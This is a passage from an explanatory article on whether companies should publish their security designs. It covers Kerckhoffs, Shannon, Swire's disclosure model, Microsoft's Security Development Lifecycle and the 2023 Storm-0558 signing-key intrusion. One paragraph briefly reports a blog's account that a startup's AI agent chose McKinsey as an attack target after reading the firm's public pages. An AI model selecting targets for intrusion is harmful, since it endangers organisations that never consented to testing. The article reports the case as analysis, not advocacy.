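# Published enterprise security architectures and what happened after their publication

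## What publishing a security design reveals, and how its effects can be judged

A published security architecture is a company's public account of how its defenses are designed, in the form of a paper, a guide, a description of a process or a release of code. The main cases come from four companies. Microsoft has described its Security Development Lifecycle, the security steps its engineers must follow when they build software, since 2004. Apple has published a guide to the security of its devices since 2012. Netflix began to release its internal security tools in 2014. In the same year, Google published the first paper on BeyondCorp, a system in which being on the company network does not in itself give an employee access to anything.

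Security engineers have long disagreed about whether companies should publish their security designs. Researchers who would report a flaw can read a published design, but so can attackers who would exploit one. How much either group learns depends on what the company has published.

### Levels of disclosure

A company reveals the least when it publishes only its principles, such as checking every request for access regardless of where it comes from. Another firm can adopt that rule, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether the company follows the rule itself. An account of the development process describes what engineers do before a product ships, such as listing the ways an attacker might abuse a feature. Competitors can copy these steps, but attackers gain little because the steps reveal almost nothing about any particular product.

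A system architecture shows which components exist, which of them rely on which, and where the keys are stored. That is enough for readers to look for mistakes in the design and for an attacker to decide which component is worth attacking. Source code lets outsiders search for programming errors, but they still cannot tell whether the program on their phone or on the company's servers came from that code. They can check this if the company provides a verifiable build. A build is the finished program that a machine runs, and it is verifiable when outsiders have the means to confirm that it matches the published code, for instance by compiling the code themselves and comparing the results.

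A company does not have to follow these levels in order. It may release the full code of one tool and never describe how it uses the tool. Outsiders can also learn about an unpublished design through reverse engineering, which means examining a finished product to work out how it functions. This works on anything an attacker can buy or download, but far less well on a system that runs only on a company's own servers.

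At every level, a company can withhold operational secrets such as its keys, current configuration, alarm thresholds and lists of exceptions to rules. Schneier (2002), in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, wrote that on an ordinary computer network the exact settings of firewalls and intrusion detectors need more secrecy than the devices' positions on the network, which in turn need more than their brands. Lists of exceptions are harder to decide about, because they are useful both to attackers and to people assessing the company's claims. If a company writes that all its applications sit behind one gateway when forty old ones do not, an attacker would want the names of those forty, but so would anyone trying to judge whether the claim is true.

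### What Kerckhoffs and Shannon claimed

Advocates of openness usually cite *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), a French article in which Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use among themselves for an unlimited time. One of them, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant keeping the tables, dictionaries or machines secret, and he expressly excluded the key. His reason was practical. The French army relied on a code dictionary, and if officers at every rank carried a copy, the enemy might capture one in any engagement, even without treachery.

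Kerckhoffs went further than the requirement. He argued that the army should accept only a method that its schools could teach openly, that pupils could pass on to anyone and that neighboring countries could copy. He expected this to improve training, since officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that give away the key. He did not claim in this argument that examination by strangers would strengthen a cipher. Schneier's explanation is that publication had little to offer in 1883 because there was no large community of cryptographers to examine a published cipher.

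Another of Kerckhoffs's six requirements, that correspondents be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will, matters as much for companies. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, note that readers often forget the part about changing it. A password is a good secret because its owner can replace it in a minute, while a data center's layout is a poor one because a company could not change it for years after a leak. Kerckhoffs considered the ability to change keys essential but warned against relying on it in the confusion of a long campaign.

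In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon wrote that "the enemy knows the system being used," a modeling assumption he adopted to make the mathematics tractable. He treated a cipher as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ. The key i, chosen with probability pᵢ, determines which transformation the sender uses to turn the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. The enemy in the model knows the whole family and all the probabilities, but not which i the sender chose.

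Shannon anticipated the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. One of his answers is that the definition can count their uncertainty as part of the key. If a codebreaker cannot tell which of three types of cipher the sender used, that adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the key, whereas the scrambled alphabet of a simple substitution cipher has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits. His other answer is that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because users must expect the enemy to find it out eventually. So on Shannon's account, hiding a design can add a little security for a while, but nobody should depend on it.

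Neither text supports the absolute slogan "no security through obscurity", where obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a defense works. A column in Communications of the ACM noted that hiding a key is itself a kind of obscurity. A corporate network also resembles airline security more than it resembles a cipher. Schneier pointed out that mathematics lets a cryptographer put all the necessary secrets into a key, whereas airline security has dozens of secrets that no one can compress that way, from the design of the cockpit door to the settings of the bomb detectors.

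He advised keeping the number of secrets small and treating publication as a separate decision. He thought publication was worthwhile when a sizeable group of people is able and willing to evaluate the design, and when others on the same side need to build something similar. Missile guidance does not meet the second condition, because publishing a design would help potential enemies but few friendly builders.

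### When disclosure helps

The law professor Peter Swire (2004) modeled this kind of judgment in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. He began with the conflict between the programmers' slogan and the wartime warning that loose lips sink ships. He wrote that both are often wrong in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, his announcement of the article on a security mailing list. His model sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, and he named the four combinations.

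| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

An army can identify its own people and order them to adopt a better defense, so it gains little from publishing that defense. Publication is more useful when a system's users are many and unknown to each other, and no one can inform only the friendly ones or order them to install a fix.

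How much attackers gain from a published design depends on what they could have found out for themselves. Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it will not catch one who has already got past it, or the friends he has told. Hiding a defense is therefore less useful the more often attacks repeat, the more attackers learn from each, and the more freely they share what they learn. Hiding works poorly for software on all three counts. Suppose a programmer sets traps on eleven of the twelve ways into a program, so that a wrong step freezes it permanently. An intruder with a single copy would probably fail, but one with many copies can try all twelve ways and post the answer online.

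An intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists, which is not true of the pit. Swire concluded that defenders have good reason to keep their detection methods confidential even when the rest of the system is open. An alarm threshold belongs among the operational secrets for the same reason. Keys deserve secrecy for a related reason, since obtaining one user's key gives an attacker no head start on the next user's.

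Dave Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected on the mailing list that an attacker can run any program as often as he needs to. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. The company cases differ on this point. Anyone can buy a phone or an operating system and take it apart, so a guide to its design should give a determined attacker less new information than a paper on an in-house access system.

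What attackers learn is harder to quantify. Adam Shostack raised this difficulty in a review of the article, and Swire agreed. Swire's 2001 interviews with network security experts had suggested that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, partly because many intruders followed a script and did not know what to do when a step failed. This limit has since weakened. In July 2026 the training firm PentesterLab (2026) argued that AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to turn small pieces of public information into working attacks. This probably makes a published hint more useful to an unskilled attacker, but also shortens the time that a product's undocumented design stays unknown.

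Defenders can also learn from disclosure. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, argued that hiding weaknesses makes them less likely to be fixed and more likely to be exploited. However, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, found that attacks spread faster and reached more of their potential targets after full public disclosure of a software flaw than after limited disclosure. Neither result applies directly to architecture papers, because both works concern flaws, which an attacker can use almost at once, while an attacker who reads an architecture paper still has to find a way in.

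The following example uses illustrative numbers to compare the harms and benefits of publication. A serious breach would cost a company $50 million, and the company faces a 4 percent chance of one each year while its design stays private. Its expected annual loss is therefore 0.04 × $50 million, or $2 million. Publication raises the chance of a breach by h percentage points because it saves attackers some work, and lowers it by r points because outsiders report flaws that the company then fixes. Preparing the document costs $100,000 a year.

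| | Product on public sale | In-house system |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers (h) | 0.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Help to defenders (r) | 1.0 point | 0.3 points |
| Chance of a breach after publication | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Expected loss, with the cost of the document | $1.7 million | $2.7 million |
| Change from $2 million | saves $0.3 million | costs $0.7 million |

Attackers could have taken the product apart without the document, and researchers can test what they read on their own copy. Publishing the in-house system's design shows attackers things they could not have seen otherwise, while researchers have little to test. Publication saves money overall when r exceeds h by more than 0.2 points, the margin that covers the $100,000. The figures are yearly averages, and in practice the harm may come first, because attackers can use a document the day it appears, while r grows only as people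 find flaws and the company repairs them.

The sum also leaves out the effects on other firms. Suppose 20 other firms with as much at stake copy the in-house design, and each cuts its annual chance of a breach by 0.1 percentage points. Together they avoid $1 million a year in expected losses, which is more than publication costs the company. The company would still not publish if it considered only its own finances.

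### Three outcomes and the evidence for them

The calculation contains the three outcomes to look for in the company cases. Targeted attacks, the harm behind h, are attacks on the company or its users that exploit something in the published document. Outside scrutiny, the source of r, is examination of the system by people the company does not employ, such as academics, auditors and official reviewers. It also includes work done for bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws privately. Better standards are the gain to the other 20 firms, through either copying or competition. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy* Schneier argued that public reporting of network outages forces telephone companies to improve, because customers can compare them. Adoption of a published design is not enough to show better standards, because a firm can cite a famous design in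 its plans without becoming safer.

Showing that any of these things came after publication does not prove that publication caused them. The clearest evidence is a citation, such as a researcher naming the guide as a starting point or a government standard referring to the design. Attackers rarely provide such evidence. The blog phantomcorgi reports an unusual case, on thin evidence: an AI agent from the security startup CodeWall chose the consultancy McKinsey as a target after reading the firm's public policy on reporting flaws and its announcements about its AI platform. If the report is right, those pages helped the agent choose a target, which is much less than helping it break in.

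Some attacks need a detail that the document was the first to make public. Checking for such a detail is the best test when the attacker is secretive, because an investigator can apply it to the attack itself without knowing what the attacker read. But the investigator has to rule out other sources of the detail. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a textbook, lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as ways a system falls into enemy hands. An attack or research finding is a traceable use if a citation or a detail of this kind proves that it draws on the document.

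Timing is weaker evidence. Attacks that begin a few months after a component's description appears may have been prompted by it, but companies often describe a component when they launch it, and a new component attracts attention with or without a paper. Timing is more useful for ruling out a cause, since a document cannot have influenced anything that happened before it was written.

Lastly, one can compare a documented part of a system with a similar part that the company left undocumented. If both had similar security outcomes, publication probably made little difference. Good pairs are scarce because companies tend to document the most important parts, which attackers also target. The number of reported flaws is also an unreliable measure, because researchers who have a guide to a component will look harder at it and find more, even if it is the more secure of the two.

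Attackers do not report what they learn from published designs, which limits how well the effects of publication can be judged. In Dark Reading's *Disclosure Helps Bad Guys*, a researcher who publishes attack techniques conceded that such researchers can never be sure whether they are helping criminals or whether the criminals already knew. The locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs, who picked state-of-the-art locks in public in 1851, was more confident. According to the encyclopedia article *Security through obscurity*, he answered such worries by saying that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them." He may well have been right about locks, which any rogue could buy, but it is less clear that his answer applies to a system no outsider has seen. Researchers and the drafters of standards, unlike attackers, have good reason to name their sources, so a count of traceable uses will tend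 to show more benefits than harms even if the harms are just as common.

Companies also bias the record by choosing what to publish. They tend to describe designs they are proud of, so a documented system may have few breaches because of qualities it had before publication. Commercial motives add to this bias. Swire's 2006 follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats disclosure as partly a competitive decision, since openness can attract business and secrecy can protect an advantage. Companies also leave things out of the designs they publish. When intruders get in through an old account that the published design never mentioned, the breach is poor evidence that publication helped them, though it does suggest how incomplete the document was.

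## Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle: what was published from 2004 and who adopted it

In 2001 Code Red and Nimda attacked Microsoft's web server software, Internet Information Services. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help. According to *Secure Software Lifecycle*, part of the cybersecurity reference work CyBOK, the research company Gartner told its clients to stop using the software, though it seldom told them to avoid a particular product. Two more worms, SQL Slammer and Blaster, spread through Microsoft products in 2003.

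Microsoft already had a small team, the Secure Windows Initiative, that helped developers secure their features. Michael Howard, who worked on it, recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the approach worked but could not scale to the size of the company. Because developers kept asking the same questions, he and David LeBlanc put the answers in a book, *Writing Secure Code*. In December 2001 he gave Bill Gates a copy after a two-hour meeting about security flaws.

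On January 15, 2002, Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. He wrote that when developers faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security." The Register printed the memo in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) and wondered whether it was a public relations smokescreen.

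The memo contained little detail about method. The Windows Server 2003 team, whose product was already in testing, responded with a "security push", in which the whole team took training and then searched the code for flaws. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) explained that these pushes squeezed work that belonged at every stage of development into a short period. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) spreads that work across the stages. Microsoft launched it as a mandatory policy in July 2004. Steve Lipner, who directed the company's security engineering strategy, presented it at a conference that December, and the updated paper went online in March 2005.

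### The stages of the process

The SDL covered almost any program that would handle personal data, run in an organization or connect to a network. Games for very young children were exempt if they did not weaken the computer they ran on. Engineers on covered products had to take security training every year. Lipner and Howard thought this necessary because graduates who had studied security usually knew about encryption but not about buffer overruns. In a buffer overrun, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and an attacker can use the excess to take control.

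When a product team plans a new version, the central security team assigns it an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The adviser stays with the product until release and tells the team which security conditions it must meet, given the product's size and risk.

During design, the team tries to reduce the attack surface, the parts of a program that an outsider can reach. It leaves features that few customers need switched off by default. The team then makes a threat model of each component, listing the assets the component must protect and the interfaces through which someone could reach them. For each threat, the team estimates the risk and chooses a countermeasure.

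For example, a company's employees might claim expenses by uploading photographs of receipts to a small program written in C. The assets are the receipts, the payment records and the server. The interfaces are the upload form, the page for editing claims and the links that display stored receipts. In the table below, which uses invented scores, the team rates likelihood and harm from 1 to 3 and multiplies them.

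| Threat | Likelihood × harm | Countermeasure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee changes the number in a link and sees a colleague's receipt | 3 × 2 = 6 | Check on every request that the user may see that receipt | Request someone else's receipt |
| A doctored file overruns a buffer and gives its sender control of the server | 2 × 3 = 6 | Check all lengths; run the program with few privileges | Upload thousands of damaged files |
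| An employee raises the amount of a claim after approval | 1 × 3 = 3 | Lock approved claims | Try to edit one |
| Someone fills the disk with huge files | 2 × 1 = 2 | Refuse files above 5 MB | Upload a 6 MB file |

Nobody has written the program yet, so the design is still easy to change. Suppose the first design accepted uploads from anywhere on the internet, and the team now restricts the program to the office network. Fewer people can send a doctored file, so the likelihood of that threat falls from 2 to 1 and its score from 6 to 3. The threat from curious colleagues keeps its score of 6 because they are already on the network. Howard complained in *How Do They Do It?* that too many people bolt security technology onto a program and declare it secure. Encrypting the connection to the receipt program, for instance, would not change any of the four scores.

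Once coding begins, programmers must not use certain C functions that copy text without checking its length. Suppose the receipt program sets aside 64 bytes for a file name and copies the name with strcpy, one of the banned functions. A name of 200 characters, plus the zero byte that marks its end, runs 137 bytes past the space. The approved replacement, strcpy_s, requires the programmer to state the size of the space and does not copy a name that is too long. Programmers also run tools such as PREfast, which scan source code for errors like this one. The tools miss some errors, so trained colleagues still have to read the code.

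Testers find further errors by fuzzing, which means corrupting valid input and watching how the program responds. Howard's suggestions included swapping random bytes in a file and making numbers far too large. A tester of the receipt program might change an image's stated width and height to 65,536 pixels each. If the program multiplies these as 32-bit numbers, the product, 2³², wraps around to zero. The program then reserves no memory for the image, and the pixels overwrite whatever is stored nearby.

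When the features are complete, the team holds a security push to update its threat models and reread the code, including old code from earlier versions. Two to six months before the software is finished, the central security team begins a final security review. It sends out a questionnaire with questions such as whether any component listens on unauthenticated connections. It also rechecks bugs that developers had dismissed as harmless, and testers try to break into the riskiest parts. Nobody expects the review to find every remaining flaw. If the break-in tests found many flaws, Lipner and Howard wanted the team to return to the stage that had failed, since fixing only those flaws would leave the cause in place.

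After Microsoft releases a product, its staff investigate the flaws that outsiders report. They record which test or tool could have caught each flaw and whether the training or the rules should change. At first Microsoft used these findings to revise the SDL every six months.

Lipner and Howard reported that the central team agreed threat modeling was the most valuable component of the SDL, though they described the evidence as anecdotal. They argued that bug counts understate its value because it prevents some bugs from being introduced.

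### What the vulnerability counts show

Within days of the memo, Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned that progress toward trustworthy software would be hard to measure. Microsoft chose to measure it by counting the security bulletins it issues with its fixes. Lipner and Howard compared Windows 2000, which predated the SDL, with Windows Server 2003, whose developers had followed most of the SDL's steps. In the first year after each release, Microsoft issued 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, according to *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005).

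The paper also compared two other products, SQL Server 2000 and Exchange 2000, before and after a service pack (a large bundle of fixes) whose developers had held a security push. It covered 24 months on either side for SQL Server and 18 months for Exchange. Gates had given figures for the same products in 2004, over different periods. Microsoft quoted him as counting 13 bulletins for SQL Server in the 15 months before its service pack and 3 in the 15 months after, and 7 for Exchange in the 21 months before and 1 in the 21 months after.

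Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, disputed the Windows bulletin counts in Gates's progress report. *Gates Makes Case for Progress by Microsoft on Security* (Bekker, 2004) had relayed Gates's figures, and *Windows Server 2003 security questioned* (Rossi, 2004) reported Wilcox's own. CNET News.com had published another count that January.

| Who counted | Period after release | Windows 2000 | Windows Server 2003 | Fall |
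|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET News.com, January 2004 | 6 months | 32 | 14 | 56% |
| Gates, March 2004 (critical or important only) | 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Wilcox, April 2004 | 320 days (newer system: almost a year) | 28 | 15 | 46% |
| Lipner and Howard, March 2005 | 1 year | 62 | 24 | 61% |

All four counts fell, but they are inconsistent with one another. CNET found more bulletins for Windows 2000 in six months than Wilcox found in 320 days. Microsoft's own figure for that system rose from 40 to 62 when the period grew by only 45 days, which suggests that the company had changed how it counted. Wilcox suspected that a change in Microsoft's severity ratings had exaggerated the improvement. Microsoft's reply, *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), says that the company had re-rated the old bulletins on the new scale. That is a fair answer to the complaint about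 ratings, although Microsoft's own employees did the re-rating used to judge the company's progress.

A single bulletin can also cover several flaws. One critic on the Information Security News mailing list wrote that Microsoft had a long history of silently fixing serious flaws in the same updates as publicized ones, so the totals meant "absolutely nothing." That goes too far, but readers cannot tell from the bulletins how many flaws Microsoft fixed silently.

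According to Epstein (2004), in *Review of the 20th Annual Computer Security Applications Conference*, Lipner said he relied on reports from outsiders because Microsoft could not control them and so could not fudge the numbers. However, the number of reports also depends on how many people are looking. In 2005 Lipner told eWeek that the SDL had "driven security researchers to look elsewhere." If he was right, reports fell partly because researchers lost interest, and flaws that nobody was looking for remained in the software.

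Microsoft did not build the same product with and without the SDL, so it had no control group. Its yearly number of security bulletins had also varied widely before the SDL existed. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) counted 100 bulletins in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002. The number fell by 40 percent in 2001, the year of Code Red and Nimda, so it is a poor guide even to how much harm customers suffered.

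Lipner and Howard themselves thought it premature to make conclusive claims. At the conference where Lipner presented the SDL, someone asked a panel that included him whether there was scientific evidence that any development process helps security. Epstein recorded the answer as "No." Years later, researchers were still looking for ways to test such processes, as the seminar report *Empirical Evaluation of Secure Development Processes* shows.

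Running the same test on several versions of a product gives better evidence. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner cited the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, who had fuzzed different versions of Microsoft Office and found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 but only 7 potential ones in Office 2010. Because the same person tested both versions, a loss of interest cannot explain the difference. However, fuzzing finds only certain kinds of flaws, and Microsoft had already been using it to look for those kinds.

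Counts from different years have since become even harder to compare. In *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026), Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft had fixed over 1,400 flaws in that month alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company attributed the volume to language models. It is much more likely that Microsoft has become better at finding flaws, many of them in old code, than that the quality of its software has collapsed, as the logic of the 2005 comparison would imply.

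### Adoption by other companies

Lipner told eWeek that Microsoft was sharing the SDL because attackers would turn to other companies' software as Microsoft's improved. In November 2005, Microsoft (2005) announced that outside developers could use PREfast and another of its code analysis tools through Visual Studio, its programming software. Howard and Lipner (2006) published a book on the SDL in May 2006.

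Microsoft began publishing its detailed process guidance in 2008, starting with a 78-page online document that omitted technologies available only inside the company. It then released free tools, including one for drawing threat models and a simple fuzzer called MiniFuzz. From 2010 it also released some of the documents under a Creative Commons license, which let other organizations adapt the text for their own manuals if they did so non-commercially and shared the result on the same terms.

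Shostack, in *Microsoft Security Lifecycle*, welcomed the publication of the SDL and noted that few other vendors were doing anything similar. He expected it to help engineers persuade their managers by arguing either "We should emulate Microsoft" or "Even Microsoft does". It is unclear how many companies followed Microsoft's example. Lipner (2010), in *The Security Development Lifecycle*, asked on a slide who used the SDL and answered, "we don't know." People could download the tools without registering, and most of the large organizations that Microsoft had advised did not want publicity. Microsoft's *Security Series #2* later named Adobe, Cisco, the Indian government's computer emergency team and an American financial industry group as adopters.

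Sanfilippo (2016), in *Security Development Lifecycle May Be Outdated*, warned that Microsoft had issued few updates to the public version in recent years while customers moved to cloud and mobile software. In 2024 Microsoft described a revised process called the "continuous SDL". Its developers now release some services several times a day, so a review months before release no longer suits them. Automated tools check the code throughout development and store the evidence that it meets each requirement. In 2023 Microsoft added six requirements, retired six and made major changes to 19.

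### From the SDL to industry and government standards

The SDL's influence on published standards is easier to trace than its adoption inside companies, because standards usually list their sources. SAFECode, an industry group that Microsoft founded with four other technology companies in 2007, publishes *Fundamental Practices for Secure Software Development*, a guide whose 2011 edition cites Howard and Lipner's book. Microsoft influenced the guide directly by helping to write it, but the other members contributed their own practices.

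The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) dates from 2009 and records what nine companies, including Microsoft, did to secure their software, based on interviews with them. It also mentions the SDL as a published method from which companies could pick. Some of BSIMM's resemblance to the SDL therefore comes from Microsoft's own answers. The rest may show only that other large companies had reached similar practices independently.

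OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, has a maturity model called SAMM. The SAMM project compared the model with the SDL and found that only four of the SDL's requirements lacked an immediate counterpart. The two are closely similar, but a later comparison cannot show that one came from the other.

The clearest case is ISO/IEC 27034-1, a 2011 international standard for application security. An annex contains a case study of how the SDL fits the standard. Microsoft later announced that the SDL met or exceeded the standard's guidance, and Scott Charney, who led its Trustworthy Computing group, urged other vendors to declare conformity too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Declares Conformity to ISO 27034-1* shows that Microsoft made the declaration itself. The declaration carries limited weight because the standard had used Microsoft's process as an illustration.

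The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Secure Software Development Framework as a white paper in 2020 and as Special Publication 800-218 in 2022. Beside each task, the framework lists existing documents that describe something similar. These include the SDL and documents it had influenced, such as BSIMM, SAFECode's guides and ISO/IEC 27034. The framework does not single out the SDL as the origin of its tasks.

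The government then required its software suppliers to follow parts of the framework. President Biden's Executive Order 14028, signed in May 2021, directed agencies to buy software from suppliers that followed secure development practices. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to collect a signed statement from each supplier, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a common form in March 2024. On the form, a company executive attests to practices such as checking code for vulnerabilities and protecting the systems developers use to build software.

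The form refers to NIST's framework, not the SDL. Code checks resemble a stage of the SDL, but the 2005 paper had no stage for protecting build systems. The order also changed the SDL, as Microsoft responded by adding a requirement that teams generate a list of each product's software components.

In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-05, which withdrew the government-wide requirement. Each agency now decides what assurance to ask of suppliers, and it may still use the form.

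### What attackers could learn from it

No investigator has publicly traced an attack to the SDL documents, although attackers could easily have read them. Howard (2005), in *Security Development Lifecycle Whitepaper Available*, announced the SDL paper on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published new flaws. The following year, Microsoft's John Lambert explained the company's methods to hackers at the Black Hat conference and asked for their comments, according to his slides, *Security Engineering in Windows Vista* (Lambert, 2006).

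The list of banned functions is probably the part most useful to an attacker. Howard wrote that programmers should remove them from old code over time, so a reader could infer that some old code still contained them. But anyone with a copy of Windows could learn more by reverse engineering it to find where these functions appeared. Attackers could also use MiniFuzz on other companies' products, though they already had other fuzzers.

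Microsoft published its method for making threat models but kept the finished models for its own products private, along with the findings of its final reviews. The finished models would have been far more revealing than the method. If the makers of the receipt program had published their table with a note that they had not yet fixed the links, an attacker would have known which weakness to try first.

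This also limited outside scrutiny, because readers could criticize the steps but not check how thoroughly a given team had carried them out. A process for writing software also reveals little about how a company protects its own servers and keys. That protection became the issue when the theft of a Microsoft signing key came to light in 2023 and led to an official review.

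## Breaches of Microsoft from 2020 to 2026, measured against its published commitments

Intruders had read Microsoft's internal material years before the theft of the signing key came to light. In December 2020, Microsoft was among the SolarWinds customers that found malicious versions of the supplier's software on their networks. Microsoft (2020) disclosed that someone had used an internal account to view source code. The company was not alarmed, because its employees could already see the code and its threat models "assume that attackers have knowledge of source code." SC Media was more concerned, noting that source code can in theory help an attacker infer weak points.

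The intruders' searches give some support to Microsoft's view. They downloaded parts of the code for Azure, its cloud service, and Exchange, its mail software. Microsoft (2021) inferred from their search terms that they wanted secrets such as passwords. Company policy forbade programmers to put secrets in code, and when staff checked the repositories, including old versions, they found no working production credentials. Microsoft did this check itself, but if it was accurate, its programmers had followed the policy, which kept the intruders from getting such credentials from the code.

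### The stolen key of 2023

When someone signs in to Microsoft's online mail, an identity system issues a token that the mail system accepts in place of a password. The identity system signs each token with a cryptographic key, and the mail system checks the signature, so anyone who holds the key can forge a token in another person's name. In 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, established in 2022, was a panel of officials and private experts that reviewed major cyber incidents for the US government.

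The key was for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and the company stopped replacing them after a major cloud outage linked to that work. It had already automated replacement for business and government (enterprise) accounts. It had no alarm to warn staff when a consumer key was too old.

A consumer key should still not have opened a government mailbox. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains the programming mistake that made this possible. In 2018 the company began to publish, in one place, the data that applications need to check signatures from its consumer and enterprise systems. Applications then had to check both that a signature was valid and that the key belonged to the right system. Microsoft's shared code library checked only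 the signature. When the mail developers switched to the common data source in 2022, they assumed that the library made both checks and did not add the missing one, so a token signed with the consumer key could open a State Department mailbox.

The group was reading mail by May 15, 2023, and perhaps earlier, since the logs covered only 30 days. On June 15 the State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail, and the next day they received alerts from a custom rule called "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium license. The Commerce Department had no such license, so it could not look back through its own logs after Microsoft told it of the intrusion on June 23. Microsoft has since given more customers access to its audit logs.

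Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. On June 26, ten days after the State Department's call, it realized that the tokens were signed with its own key. By its count, the group had reached mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It could have taken far more, because the key and the missing check together gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service.

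Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realized it had found no dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November but corrected its public account only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would misjudge their own risk. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let the key out of its secure environment, but it has not shown how.

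### Which failures the SDL covered

The SDL's stages cover the software that Microsoft writes. Storm-0558 benefited from several kinds of failure, which the table compares with the process Microsoft described in 2005.

| Failure | Consequence | Within the SDL? |
|---|---|---|
| Mail developers did not check which system a key belonged to | A consumer key opened enterprise mailboxes | Yes, as part of design and coding |
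| Staff stopped replacing consumer keys | A key due for retirement in 2021 still worked in 2023 | No, because this is the running of a service |
| Microsoft had no alarm for tokens it had not issued | A customer noticed the intrusion first | Partly, since a threat model could have called for one |
| Microsoft let an engineer's infected laptop onto its network | The group got into the corporate network in 2021 | No, because this is corporate security |

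The laptop belonged to an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes this earlier intrusion probably led to the theft of the key, but it has no direct evidence.

The SDL should prevent errors like this missing check. A threat model of the mail system would list tokens as a way to gain access, and a tester could try a token signed with the wrong key. Because Microsoft keeps its finished threat models private, outsiders cannot tell whether the mail team skipped this step or took it and missed the flaw.

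The check would have protected the State Department but not the owners of personal accounts, because the consumer key was valid for those accounts. Retiring the key on time would have protected both groups, so it was the more important safeguard, but the published process did not cover it.

### The Gates memo as a yardstick

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul." It gave seven reasons. Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors, had relied on a customer to notice the intrusion and had failed to detect the infected laptop. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for instance, kept a record of the credentials it issued, where possible, so that it could recognize a forgery. Microsoft had also left a false public statement uncorrected for months,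 and hackers working for another government had since broken into its corporate email. Finally, the Board said that Microsoft must meet the highest standards because so much depends on its products.

The Board quoted Gates's 2002 memo, including the sentence about choosing security over features, to show how far Microsoft had fallen short. It wrote that the company "has drifted away from this ethos" and needed to restore it immediately. In line with the memo, the Board recommended that Microsoft consider holding back work on new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements.

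Officials thus used a statement of priorities, in the company's own words, as a standard 22 years later. The memo contained no technical standards, so for those the Board turned to the practices of cloud companies, largely as the companies had described them in briefings. These practices included replacing keys automatically, perhaps every month, and limiting each key to one customer.

The report does not mention the SDL, a much more detailed commitment than the memo, and the Board gave no reason for leaving it out. The Board may have seen little use for the SDL because the failures it stressed were mostly in how Microsoft ran its services. Measuring Microsoft against the published SDL would also have been hard without the company's private records. The Board urged cloud companies to base their identity systems on a rigorous threat model, as the SDL would require, but it did not connect this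 advice to Microsoft's process.

Microsoft cooperated fully, and the Board believed the company had answered every question as well as it could. Adam Shostack called the review a "well-earned rebuke" in *CSRB Report on Microsoft*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He thought calling it blistering was unfair because the Board had clearly given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

### Midnight Blizzard and the SharePoint attacks

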